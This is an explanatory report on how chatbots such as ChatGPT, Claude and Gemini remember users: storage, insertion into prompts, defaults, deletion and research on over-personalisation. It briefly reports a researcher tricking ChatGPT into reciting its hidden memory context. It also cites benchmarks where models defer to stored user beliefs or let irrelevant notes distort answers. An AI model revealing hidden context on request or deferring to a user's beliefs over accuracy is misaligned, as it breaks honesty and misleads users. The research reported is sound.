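# Should chatbots automatically use what they know about a user?

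## What does it mean for a chatbot to use your context automatically?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to write replies from large amounts of text. The first versions began every conversation with no information about the user. In April 2024, OpenAI added a memory feature to ChatGPT that carried details from one conversation into the next. Anthropic and Google have since added memory to Claude and Gemini, and in January 2026 Google released a test version of a feature that lets Gemini also draw on a user's email and photos.

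Memory saves people from repeating themselves, but it also lets a remark in one conversation shape an answer weeks later, when the user has not asked for that and may not notice. People disagree about whether chatbots should work this way by default, partly because "automatically" can describe how a detail is stored, how it is used, or both.

For example, a user might mention in a chat about packed lunches that she has coeliac disease, a condition in which eating gluten damages the gut. Some weeks later she asks the same chatbot to find her a restaurant, and later still to write a cover letter for a job with a catering company. The chatbot should consider her condition when it picks the restaurant, but most people would probably not want the letter to mention it.

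### The model itself does not change

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights stay fixed once training ends and the model is in use, so telling the chatbot about coeliac disease doesn't change them. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes three things that people tend to group together as a chatbot's "memory". Parametric memory is what training left in the weights, a compressed and imperfect record of the training text. This is where a chatbot gets the fact that barley contains gluten. Contextual memory is the text in the context window, which is everything the model can read while it writes a reply: the company's instructions, the conversation so far, and whatever else the product adds. External memory is what the product stores outside the model, such as logs, profiles and documents.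 Only external memory can carry a user's diagnosis from March to May, and the product uses it by putting the stored text back into the context window.

A chatbot can remember things, although some people conclude otherwise because engineers often call language models "stateless". As Lin explains, the term means only that the weights do not change in ordinary use. The product around the model can store as much as its maker likes.

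A chatbot's apparent memory within a single conversation works the same way. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an explainer from the law firm ZwillGen, point out that the application usually sends the model the earlier messages, or a summary of them, along with each new one.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a test of how models handle stored notes, put this in two lines of notation. Call the stored notes M and the new question q. The product builds a prompt

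p = [M ‖ q]

where ‖ means placing one text after the other, and the model then draws its reply y from f_θ(· | p), a probability distribution over possible replies given that prompt. The θ stands for the weights, and it is the same whoever is asking. Everything personal sits in p. So a change to the notes takes effect at once, with no retraining. And because the notes and the question reach the model as one run of text, nothing in the arithmetic stops a note from affecting an answer that has no need of it.

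### From a remark about lunch to a line of text

Several steps lie between the remark and the later reply, and a product can get any of them wrong.

Some part of the system first has to identify "I have coeliac disease" as worth keeping. Usually this is a language model following written instructions, which vary a great deal. A sample set in *Beyond the Context Window* (2026), a comparison of memory methods, tells the model to extract career plans, hobbies, emotional states and mental health from the user's messages only, ignoring the chatbot's replies. By contrast, Claude does not store health topics by default, according to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, as of August 2026. The first time Claude declines to save something sensitive, it shows the user a notice with the option to allow such topics from then on. The lunch remark would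 very likely become a stored note under the sample instructions, but would remain only in the old chat under Anthropic's default.

The chatbot then writes the memory as ordinary text. The instructions in *Beyond the Context Window* call for notes that make sense on their own and include the person's name, specific details and dates. ChatGPT's model saves a memory by sending a message to a tool named "bio", and the product gives the model that text in later conversations. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a folder of text files that the model can view, rename and delete, with a standing instruction to check the folder before doing anything else.

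Stored notes also need upkeep. A note about coeliac disease stays true because the disease is lifelong, but most notes go out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, gives the example of a note that the user is going to Singapore in July. After the trip, a background process rewrites it to say that the user went to Singapore in July 2026, so that a later request for takeaway food does not return restaurants in the wrong country. In the research system described in *M2A* (2026), a separate memory manager does this work. It can search, add and delete notes, and fetch the original messages behind them. Access to the original wording matters because updating can also destroy a correct note. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and a system that is too quick to update its notes and records that the user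 is no longer allergic. For the woman in the example, that would be worse than having no memory, since the next restaurant search would use a false note that looks the same as a true one.

Before each reply, the product has to choose which notes to include. If there are only a few, it can include them all, which Pulipaka and colleagues describe as the usual design in deployed systems; their own test used sets of 4 to 16 notes. It can't include years of email, though. According to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's account of its new feature, Gemini 3 has a context window of one million tokens (words or parts of words), and a user's emails and photos often exceed this by orders of magnitude. Google's system therefore searches the user's data for each request and puts what seems relevant into the window.

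Such searches often rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts on related subjects close together. A request for a dinner recommendation can therefore retrieve a note about gluten even if the request never mentions gluten. But closeness of subject is a poor guide to usefulness. A cover letter for a catering job also involves food, so the search that finds the gluten note for the restaurant recommendation may well retrieve it for the letter too.

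What the product has chosen, it inserts. The best public picture of the inserted text comes from Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a 2025 blog post in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger got ChatGPT to print the material its model was receiving. He found a numbered list of dated notes, then longer sections on the user's preferences, interests and past topics, and then about forty recent conversations with the user's messages but not the chatbot's replies. OpenAI has since rebuilt the system, and a model can garble its own instructions when it recites them, as Rehberger warned, though he checked the layout on two accounts. On that pattern, with invented notes, the restaurant request would reach the model roughly like this:

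```
Saved memories
1. [2026-03-02] The user has coeliac disease and cannot eat gluten.
2. [2026-03-09] The user prefers short answers.

Find me somewhere for dinner near the station on Friday.
```

The user typed only the last line. If the product always inserts everything, that line is all that changes when she asks for the cover letter.

Inserted text can show up in a response where the user doesn't want it. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison describes uploading a photo of a dog to ChatGPT and asking for a picture of it in a pelican costume. The picture included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that it was partly because he had mentioned being there before. A chatbot's explanation of its own output is weak evidence, but Willison had not asked for a sign, and the summary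 of his past chats did name the town.

Deletion comes last and can be awkward because the detail may by then exist in several copies. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* (as of October 2026) says that to remove a saved memory, users should delete both the memory and the chat in which they first shared the information, along with any copies in the memory summary, stored files and connected apps. Telling ChatGPT not to mention the subject again reduces later references but leaves the original in place.

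### Five places the text can come from

The simplest source of context is custom instructions, where the user writes what the chatbot should know and how it should respond. Saved memories are short notes that the system writes, either at the user's request or on its own. Chat-history memory is a summary of past conversations, or a selection from them, that the system keeps updating. With on-demand recall, the chatbot searches past conversations when the user asks it to. Connected apps are outside sources that the user has allowed the chatbot to read, such as email, calendars and photo libraries.

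Saved memories and chat-history memory have become harder to tell apart. OpenAI now offers an "improved memory" that maintains one broad summary, and treats the older list of individual notes as a legacy option. Claude used to refresh a summary of past chats once a day, but now saves separate topics during the conversation. The five-way division is still useful for working out what reaches the model, though. The table follows the example through each source, using invented wording and assuming that the system would store a health detail.

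| Source | Text added to the restaurant request | Text added to the cover-letter request |
|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | "I have coeliac disease. Keep answers short." (if she wrote this herself) | The same |
| Saved memories | "The user has coeliac disease and cannot eat gluten." | The same, unless a selection step drops it |
| Chat-history memory | "The user often asks for quick packed lunches and avoids gluten because of coeliac disease." | "The user avoids gluten because of coeliac disease and likes to eat out on Fridays." |
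| On-demand recall | Nothing, unless she asks the chatbot to check what she said about her diet; then an excerpt from the lunch chat | Nothing, unless she asks |
| Connected apps | From an old booking email: "Table for two. Kitchen note: one guest is coeliac." | From a CV in her files: "Assistant cook, school canteen, 2023 to 2025." Possibly the booking email too |

The chat-history row includes a guess that one request for a Friday dinner reflects a habit. Summarising can easily introduce small inferences like this. Connected apps lead to a different kind of error, because transaction records are easy to misread. Venkatachary lists a case in which Gemini takes a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets as a sign of the user's own taste, when the tickets were a present for a brother. The kitchen note is also easy to misread, because it doesn't identify which of the two guests is coeliac.

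On-demand recall keeps the diagnosis out of the letter without requiring any judgement from the model. But the user has to remember to ask for it when she wants a restaurant, and she could then type "gluten-free" nearly as easily. Sources that the chatbot uses automatically help most with the dinner request, but the model then has to work out that the same note doesn't belong in the letter. Pulipaka and colleagues grade that judgement by a sensible standard, under which a stored detail belongs in a reply if the user asked for it, if a correct answer needs it, or if it materially improves the result. A mere connection in meaning is not enough. By that standard, coeliac disease belongs in the restaurant answer but not in the letter, unless she is applying to a gluten-free kitchen and wants to mention it. Anthropic's default is never to write the note, which keeps the diagnosis out of the letter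 but doesn't help with the dinner request.

### Three choices that "automatic" can cover

Users decide what goes into their custom instructions, but ChatGPT has mostly decided for itself what to store as saved memories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved memories from ChatGPT users who had requested their own data under European law and donated it. A search of the message before each memory for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "save" found an explicit request in 84 cases, about 4%. The true share is probably a little higher, because a word search will miss requests phrased in other ways. In the conversations where ChatGPT saved anything, it did so after roughly one message in eleven. OpenAI describes saved memories as having depended on strong cues such as an instruction to remember, but clear instructions were rare in this data.

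When to use a stored detail is a separate decision. Under OpenAI's older guidance, as Dash and colleagues recorded it in January 2026, ChatGPT considered saved memories in every reply. By October 2026, OpenAI described ChatGPT as looking for relevant context when that is likely to improve the response, so the system decides for each message. When a user asks for a restaurant, it may add their remembered diet to the search terms it sends out. Alternatively, the user can decide. *MemCog* (2026), a research design for chatbot memory, includes instructions for both approaches. In "reactive" use, the model searches memory when the user explicitly asks about the past, while in "proactive" use it checks whenever a person, place or topic might connect to something stored. The instructions mark proactive use as more important.

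Whether the user can see any of this is a third choice, separate from the other two. ChatGPT has shown an "Updated saved memory" notice when it writes a note. It can also list sources beneath a reply, although OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor. Gemini may display the word "Personalizing" while it works. But Rehberger found that users of the 2025 version of ChatGPT's chat-history memory could not edit the profile it had built, and could see it only by tricking the model into reciting it.

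Willison objected to some of these choices but not others. He was content with the original saved memories, which the system sometimes wrote unprompted, because he could browse the list and delete what he disliked. The summary of past chats bothered him because it entered every new conversation without his permission or control. In *9 posts tagged “llm-memory”*, a set of notes on his blog, Willison welcomed the first version of Claude's memory in September 2025. That version searched old chats only when a user invoked it, and it showed the search on screen. But even on-demand search works only if the product has automatically kept the old conversations. Someone who dislikes "automatic memory" may be objecting to the storage, the unprompted use, or the lack of notice, and fixing one of these may not fix the others.

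In this report, "automatic use" means that the system decides to store or apply personal context without being asked to in that conversation. This ranges from a single visible note about diet to a search of someone's inbox.

### Memory is not training

A chatbot can remember a user even if its model never trained on their conversations. It does this by keeping notes in a database outside the model, where the company can find them, show them to the user, correct them and delete them. Companies can also use conversations to train later models, which has different consequences. Training adjusts the weights of a future model that serves everyone, and nobody can afterwards find one user's diagnosis in those weights and remove it. Most such details can't be retrieved from the model, though models do sometimes reproduce passages of their training text.

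Memory and training also have separate settings. On personal ChatGPT accounts, as of October 2026, the "Improve the model for everyone" switch controls whether OpenAI may train on the user's chats and remembered information. A user can keep memory on and refuse training. She can also turn memory off and still leave her chats available for training, which most people probably don't expect.

Separate settings do not fully separate the two processes, because anything memory brings into a conversation can become part of its record. OpenAI's switch covers remembered information as well as chats. Google says it does not train Gemini directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library, but it does train on prompts and replies, and on the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that helped to produce the replies. If Gemini answers the restaurant request using the kitchen note from an old booking email,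 the email stays out of the training data, but the line about the coeliac guest may go in.

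## What do the main assistants remember by default today?

As of autumn 2026, people who open a personal account with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini generally get chat memory by default. They usually have to take another step to let the chatbot read their email, photos or files, and Google does not offer that option in most of Europe.

The widest comparison is *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, November 2026), a privacy audit that lists seven assistants with long-term memory: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Grok, the companion app Replika, and the assistant from the French company Mistral. Memory is on by default in all of them except Mistral's. The evidence is weaker for Grok and Mistral's assistant, because the audit tested only the other five, and for Grok it cites a blog post by an outside company. The audit gathered its data in June and July 2026, before Meta announced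 its Muse agent in September, and tested neither Meta AI nor Siri.

### What starts switched on

Of the three largest products, Claude has the clearest published default. According to Anthropic's help page, as of 23 November 2026, memory is on by default for individual plans (Free, Pro, Max and Ultra). It is also on by default in most organisations created on or after 31 October 2026, where each member can turn it off. In older organisations, each member has to turn it on. Memory is not on by default for organisations that handle health records under the US privacy law HIPAA, for those on Anthropic's government platforms, or for Claude for Teachers. The same person may therefore have memory on in a personal account and off at work.

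OpenAI's help page on memory, as of late October 2026, does not give a default for personal accounts or list excluded countries. OpenAI says only that features vary by plan, region, platform and workspace, so the audit is better evidence that ChatGPT's memory is on by default. When memory is on, ChatGPT can use past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and material from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the newer version of memory is off by default. An administrator can allow it, but OpenAI tells users not to enter patient information when they use it, because its health-privacy contract does not cover the feature.

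Gemini has two settings with opposite defaults. Memory, which learns from past chats, is on by default. Google announced this default for all users in Canada and again, by April 2026, in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Personal Intelligence, which reads the user's other Google services, is off by default. Google's *Gemini's Personal Intelligence now in the Arab World* states that "Connecting apps is off by default." The two are easy to confuse because Google also calls the settings menu for managing what Gemini remembers from chats "Personal Intelligence". Declining to connect apps does not turn off Memory.

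Users can give Gemini access to several services by connecting one app. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*, as of November 2026, treats Google Workspace as a single app that includes Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Chat and several other services. Users can also connect their contacts, Google Wallet, Photos, YouTube, and a group of search services that includes Maps and Shopping. Gemini also gets access to anything they add to those apps later. Depending on the user's settings, Gemini may use Photos to infer the user's relationships to people in the pictures and where the user has been, partly by matching the user's face with locations and times.

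After that one decision, use is automatic. On a help page from March 2026, when the feature was open only to paying users in the US, Google said that Personal Intelligence is on in every new chat unless the user turns it off for that chat. Google did take the initial choice fairly seriously, though. According to the same page, when it launched the feature, it disconnected Workspace and Photos for people who had linked them to Gemini under the older arrangement, and they had to connect them again.

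Google has since extended the choice beyond the Gemini app. *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours* (Stein, 2026) announced on 23 November that users could opt in to connecting Wallet, Drive and Gemini itself to AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google Search. Connecting apps may also affect advertising, which Google revised its privacy policy in October to allow (Sood, 2026, *Google makes a privacy policy exception*).

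### Where the features are missing

According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, as of late November 2026, Google's connected apps feature is rolling out worldwide except in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. It is available only to adults with personal accounts, not on business or education accounts.

It is unclear whether Gemini's chat memory is now available across the EU. Google left out Europe at first when it extended the feature to people without a subscription, according to the technology site PhoneArena. The UK has since received it. In its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the accompanying questions and answers, last updated on 26 October, Google tells users covered by EU or UK law that it relies on their consent for Memory. That wording would make sense whether Memory were available across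 the EU or only in the UK.

That statement seems to conflict with the UK announcement, because consent usually means an active choice and a setting that is on by default doesn't require one. Both can be true only if Gemini asks UK users to agree before it begins using their past chats.

Anthropic lists no excluded countries for Claude's memory. This doesn't prove that memory works everywhere, but Anthropic's help page details which plans and organisations differ, so it would probably have mentioned a regional exclusion there.

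### Health, religion and other sensitive subjects

The woman with coeliac disease from the earlier example would have a different experience with each assistant. ChatGPT may remember her condition, since OpenAI tells users that memory can include sensitive information they share. OpenAI suggests reviewing the memory settings or using a temporary chat, so she has to think of the problem first. Gemini may remember her condition too. *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) lists health among the things Gemini stores, along with where users live and what they like. Google also cautions that data from connected apps may relate to race, religion or health.

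By default, Claude doesn't save details about a user's health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity. Users can opt in to saving these details, and Claude then displays a notice each time it saves one. If the user has an old version of the mobile app that can't display the notice, Claude doesn't save the item. Opting in doesn't apply to earlier conversations, and opting out removes the sensitive items Claude has saved. Even on request, Claude will not save government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status. If Claude uses someone's linked accounts in a chat through its Personal Finance feature, it is supposed to save nothing from that chat and never search it later.

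This is the strictest default of the three, but it applies only to what Claude writes into memory. The lunch conversation stays in the user's chat history, and on paid plans she can ask Claude to search old chats, which could bring up her diagnosis. Claude also has to recognise a sensitive detail to leave it out. "Packs gluten-free lunches" looks like an ordinary food preference, but it reveals nearly as much as the diagnosis.

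### Keeping one conversation separate

All three products let people set a conversation apart, but the settings work differently. A setting may stop a chat from using memory while still letting the chat add to it, or the reverse.

ChatGPT's temporary chats never create or update memories, but they can use existing memories and custom instructions unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting. The user can't change that choice once the chat has begun. Someone who opens a temporary chat to avoid personalisation could therefore still get a personalised answer. If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary chat, and ChatGPT may draw on it later. ChatGPT can also use regular memory in locked chats, but new messages sent while a chat is locked don't affect replies elsewhere. If the user permanently unlocks the chat, the whole conversation may feed into memory.

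As of March 2026, turning off Personal Intelligence for one chat stopped Gemini from using past chats, the user's instructions and connected apps in that chat, but Gemini could still save the chat and use it to personalise a later one. Google directed people who wanted to avoid this to temporary chats. If someone turned the feature off partway through a chat, Gemini could still use the earlier part of the chat, including any personal details it had already brought in.

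Claude users can turn memory off for a chat from the "+" menu before sending the first message. Claude then neither uses memory in that chat nor adds anything from it to memory. The chat stays in the user's history, so a search from another conversation can still find it. An incognito chat doesn't appear in the history, although on Team and Enterprise plans the organisation's owners can still get it through a data export.

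Each project in Claude has its own memory, which stores what Claude learns there. When a user works inside a project, Claude uses that memory together with its general memory of her. If account memory is on, Claude can also use what it learned in the project in chats outside it. For example, if she keeps her job applications in a project, Claude could mention one of them while she is planning a dinner. To keep a project fully separate, she has to turn off "Use account memory" on the project's page. A few organisations still have the older version of Claude's memory, in which projects are separate from the start. ChatGPT has a comparable option called project-only memory. Chats in such a project can refer to one another but not to anything outside it, and outside chats can't refer to them.

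### Seeing what the assistant has stored

Claude shows its memory as a list of topics that the user can open, edit or delete. ChatGPT and Gemini rely mainly on a summary the system writes, which is quicker to read but easier to mistake for the whole record.

OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory summary is incomplete. It may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources ChatGPT does not display individually. The details that seem unsuitable for a summary might well be the ones a user would most like to check. Through Sources, a list that can appear below a reply, a user can open the past chat, file or email that contributed to an answer, delete a chat or saved memory, or mark the source as not relevant. However, Sources only shows a detail after ChatGPT has used it. Conversations shared by link do not include the list, so the sources are not passed on to other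 people.

Gemini users got something similar only in November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a page that sorts what Gemini remembers into categories such as work, relationships and interests, with a history of changes. Officially, the page is for adults in the US who pay for a Google AI plan, use Gemini in English, and have both Memory and activity-saving on. Keverenge found it working in a browser on a free account outside the US, though not in the mobile app. So did Ellis, who also found a detail from a conversation in Afrikaans listed there in English. People without the page can ask Gemini what it remembers, but she found this inconsistent. Under the official rules, Memory is on by default for many more people than can see a full account of it.

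### Turning memory off, and deleting it

Turning off Memory in ChatGPT does not delete past chats, and if the user turns it on again, ChatGPT may build new memories from them. The "Delete and turn off memory" option removes the remembered information shown in the summary but also leaves the chats, so a user who chooses it and later turns memory back on could find much of that information rebuilt. On accounts that still have a separate switch for chat history, turning that switch off schedules the information ChatGPT has derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days.

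Claude users can turn off memory in two ways. "Pause" keeps existing memories but doesn't use them, and conversations held during the pause are never added to memory. "Reset" permanently deletes all memories, including project memories. These controls are easier to predict than ChatGPT's.

Removing a single fact is harder in all three. Suppose the woman in the example has agreed to let her assistant store health details and now wants it to forget her diagnosis. In ChatGPT, choosing "Don't mention this again" won't make it forget, so she has to delete every copy of the diagnosis, including the lunch chat. Even then, OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. In Claude, she deletes the topic. If she deletes only the lunch chat, the note remains, because Anthropic no longer removes memories along with the chats they came from.

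In Gemini, she can edit the memory summary or type a request to remove the detail. Ellis tried this with a note about having two cats. Gemini could no longer say how many cats there were, but it still recalled that the user had changed something about cats in the summary. If the note had been about a health condition, that would itself be a hint. If the detail also appears in an old booking email, she has to delete the chats and disconnect the email app, because Google explained in March that Gemini can find the detail again in whichever one remains. Google has no single button that clears everything, so a user who wants to start afresh has to turn off Memory, delete the chats and turn off "Keep activity", the setting that saves Gemini chats to a Google account.

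These controls may not remove everything they appear to. In tests by Jarin and colleagues, all five products still revealed some details after deletion.

None of these services has a setting that completely stops it from using past activity. Even when memory is off or the chat is temporary, OpenAI may use limited context for safety and security in what it calls rare, high-risk situations. It treats this as separate from personalisation, and its memory controls include no switch for it. When "Keep activity" is off, Google still uses chats to protect its users and the public, sometimes with human reviewers. It deletes saved chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period, but it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

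In October, Google kept temporary chats, and chats held with "Keep activity" off, for 72 hours. On 17 November it announced separate controls for chat history and AI training, so that people can keep their history and still refuse training. *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* (McNeal, 2026) reports that, under the new controls, Google will keep chats for around two months when history is off. That is about twenty times as long as before. The change is worse for people who turned history off so that Google would store as little as possible, but people who only wanted to avoid training will no longer have to give up their history.

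The table compares personal accounts, using the companies' own pages from October and November 2026 except where the text above gives an earlier date.

| Assistant | Chat memory default | App access default | Sensitive data rule | How to see it | How to delete a fact | Regions excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On, according to Jarin and colleagues | Only apps the user has connected; depends on plan and region | Can enter memory if the user shares it | Memory summary, which is incomplete; Sources below some replies | Delete the memory, the original chat, and any copies in files or connected apps | OpenAI lists none, but says features vary by region |
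| Claude | On | No general default stated; chats that used linked financial accounts stay out of memory | Health, race, religion, politics and similar topics stay out unless the user opts in; ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers and immigration status always stay out | List of topics in settings | Delete the topic, and also the chat, which search can still find | Anthropic lists none |
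| Gemini | On; Google relies on consent under EU and UK law | Off until the user opts in | No default exclusion; connected data may touch on race, religion or health | Memory summary, officially for US subscribers only | Edit the summary, delete the chats and disconnect the app | Connected apps: European Economic Area, Switzerland, UK, Nigeria. Chat memory: available in the UK, unclear in the EU |

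## Does remembering make the answers better or worse?

Memory helps when a good answer depends on something the user has said before, and the newest systems retrieve such details well. There is much less evidence that memory leaves people better off. Several research groups have measured how stored notes make answers worse, usually by pulling them towards the user's interests, opinions or background when these are irrelevant to the question.

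### The case for automatic use

OpenAI illustrates the benefit with a user who asks what to buy for underwater photography with TTL, a system that sets flash brightness automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it has the user's camera, waterproof housing and two kinds of flash on record, so it recommends a specific trigger and warns that probably no single trigger will run both flashes automatically. OpenAI chose this example itself, but anyone who has retyped the same background into a new chat will recognise the problem. When ChatGPT's default model began to draw on more of a user's past chats, files and connected Gmail in May 2026, OpenAI again argued that people would repeat themselves less, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

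Automatic use can also supply a fact that the user would not have thought to mention. Suppose the woman with coeliac disease asks for a stir-fry recipe soon after her diagnosis. She may not know that most soy sauce contains wheat, and so may not mention her diet. A chatbot with the note can suggest a gluten-free sauce. On-demand recall would not help, because she would have to suspect a problem before asking the chatbot to check. Venkatachary similarly argues that a good list of restaurants for a trip depends on the hotel booking, the arrival time and the places the user has liked before, and that few people would type all of that into a request.

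Remembering should help people with lasting needs most. Someone with a chronic illness or a disability has to explain it in every new chat if the chatbot forgets, and leaving it out once can lead to unsafe advice.

Dash and colleagues found that users had explicitly requested only about 4% of ChatGPT's saved memories. This suggests that a chatbot that saved only what users asked it to would remember almost nothing about most of them, though it doesn't show that people wanted the other 96%.

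### How researchers test recall

The usual test is to ask questions about old conversations. *LongMemEval* (2024) has been the most influential such test. The common version, which *MemFit* (2026) describes, has 500 questions, each with its own history of about 50 conversations and 115,000 tokens. A system has to find a fact, combine facts from several conversations, reason about dates, notice when a fact has changed, and decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. The assistants of 2024 did substantially worse with the long history than without it.

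LoCoMo, from the same year, uses conversations that resemble chats between companions. According to *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), LoCoMo has ten conversations and 1,986 questions. The conversations average only 16,000 tokens, so a current model could read each one in full.

*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6% on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo, and describes the two benchmarks as near-saturated. Scores for different systems are hard to compare because developers change the model that answers the questions, the model that grades the answers, or both. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) reports 75.2% on LongMemEval with the original grading rules and grading model, and describes this as the best result under those rules. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) lists three scores for one commercial system, SuperMemory, from 81.6% to 85.2% depending on which model wrote the answers, so a gap of a few points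 between two products means little.

Newer tests are longer or closer to real work. *KV-LTM* (2026) lists several, including BEAM, with histories of up to 10 million tokens, and MemoryArena, which tests agents that carry out tasks. According to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, ChatGPT's scores on OpenAI's internal tests rose between 2025 and 2026 from 67.9% to 82.8% for recalling facts, from 55.3% to 71.3% for following preferences, and from 52.2% to 75.1% for staying accurate as time passes. These gains are large, but the new system still falls short on more than a quarter of the preference test.

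These tests measure whether a system can produce a detail when someone asks for it. *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that every correct answer in LongMemEval is a fact explicitly stated in the conversation. A high score doesn't show that the chatbot will bring up a fact at the right moment, or that the user will be glad it did.

### Are people better off?

*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) provides the best field evidence. Forty people talked to an AI diary companion for four months. In each session, the researchers randomly assigned one of seven kinds of memory, from a short summary of past conversations to a summary plus the full transcript. Accuracy on existing recall tests rose from 19.7% with the summary alone to 70.1% when the full transcript was added. But users' ratings of their sessions barely changed, with every other kind of memory scoring within 0.06 standard deviations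 of the summary alone.

This suggests that once a chatbot has a reasonable summary, storing more about the user may not make conversations better. It doesn't show that memory is useless, because everyone had at least the summary.

Sumida and colleagues think the model often failed to use what it had. In one session, a user planned to relax with music the model had recommended. The model replied that it hoped the music would bring her calm, but it named the artists only when the researchers asked which ones it had recommended. Across 72 such moments, the model with the full transcript answered 78.8% of direct questions correctly but mentioned only 7.9% of the same facts in its ordinary replies. That comparison is a bit harsh, since a good reply rarely needs every fact. On a looser measure, 22.2% of the model's replies showed any memory of the topic. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, reached 53.4%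 with only the summary.

Using memory well seemed to make users more satisfied. Satisfaction was about half a standard deviation higher when a user referred to something from an earlier chat and the reply took it into account. This is moderate evidence at best, because it comes from 48 sessions with 16 people and the researchers could not randomise whether the model succeeded. In sessions that referred back to earlier ones, users were also less satisfied when they wrote longer messages, which fits the complaint about having to repeat oneself.

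The results were less encouraging when Luke raised an old topic without a cue. This had no measurable benefit, and users took up the topic in only 19 of 64 cases. In the eight cases where the timing was poor, satisfaction was about half a standard deviation lower. Eight cases are very few, but these results are the closest thing to a direct measurement of unprompted memory use in ordinary conversation, and they don't favour it.

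*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared two stress-support chatbots, each used by 30 adults over four weeks. One remembered data from a wearable ring, such as sleep and heart rate, and the other remembered only past conversations. Perceived stress fell 14.2% in the ring group and 3.6% in the other, but the difference was not statistically significant. The ring group praised the personalisation three times as often. The researchers did not assign people at random, and an advertisement offering a smart ring may attract different people from one offering a chatbot.

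Other trials haven't tested memory. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a pilot trial with Afghan women, left it out because a chatbot that recalled past conversations might have made participants uneasy. It recommended that later trials give some participants a chatbot with memory and compare results. For now, the evidence of benefit is mostly recall scores, users' own reports and companies' examples.

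### Why an irrelevant note changes the reply

The model receives the retrieved notes and the user's question as one run of text. When it picks each next word, a calculation called attention gives every earlier word a weight. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) measured these weights in *OP-Bench* and found that a word in the retrieved notes received, on average, more than twice as much attention as a word in the question. This pattern held across every kind of task they tried, though attention is only a rough guide to what drives an answer.

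Retrieval makes this worse. When Hu and colleagues asked questions unrelated to anything in the user's history, the memory systems still returned many notes, most of them poor matches. If a search always returns something, the model has to reject the irrelevant notes itself. Notes on a related subject are even harder to reject because they look useful.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether the content of the notes caused the failures by randomly swapping notes between test cases. Failures fell by a factor of two to twelve. So a model usually fails because a particular note has some connection to the question that leads the model to use it, not merely because personal text is present.

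### Over-personalisation

Google has been fairly open about this problem, which Venkatachary calls "tunnel vision". Someone who likes coffee shops asks for an itinerary for Australia and gets one full of coffee shops. Someone with a marathon coming up asks what socks to buy and hears only about running socks.

Hu and colleagues built 1,700 test questions around three forms of over-personalisation: bringing in irrelevant details, agreeing too readily, and giving nearly the same answer to different questions. Every memory system they tested lowered the score compared with the same model without memory, by between 26% and 61%. With GPT-4o mini, the score fell from 83.1 out of 100 without memory to 56.0 with a simple search of past conversations and 41.9 with MemOS, a more elaborate system. MemOS was much better at recall, scoring 77.9% on the LoCoMo test against 48.7% for the simple search,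 so a buyer who looked only at recall would choose the system that over-personalises more.

The comparison favours the model without memory, which scored nearly 100 on avoiding irrelevant personal details because it had none to mention. The fall in factual accuracy is harder to dismiss. When a question contained a false claim connected to the user's profile, GPT-4o mini's score for resisting the claim dropped from 81.0 without memory to between 37.8 and 44.4 with it, depending on the memory system.

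Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 500 cases. In 200, a note from one part of the user's life could distort an answer about another part. In another 200, a stored belief or trait could bias an answer that should have been objective. The last 100 tested whether the model used a note that would help. The table gives failure rates for ten of the models.

| Model | Let an unrelated note distort the answer | Deferred to a stored belief or trait | Failed to use a helpful note |
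|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 83.5% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.5% | 99% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5% | 82% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 38% | 98.5% | 14% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning version | 91% | 100% | 12% |

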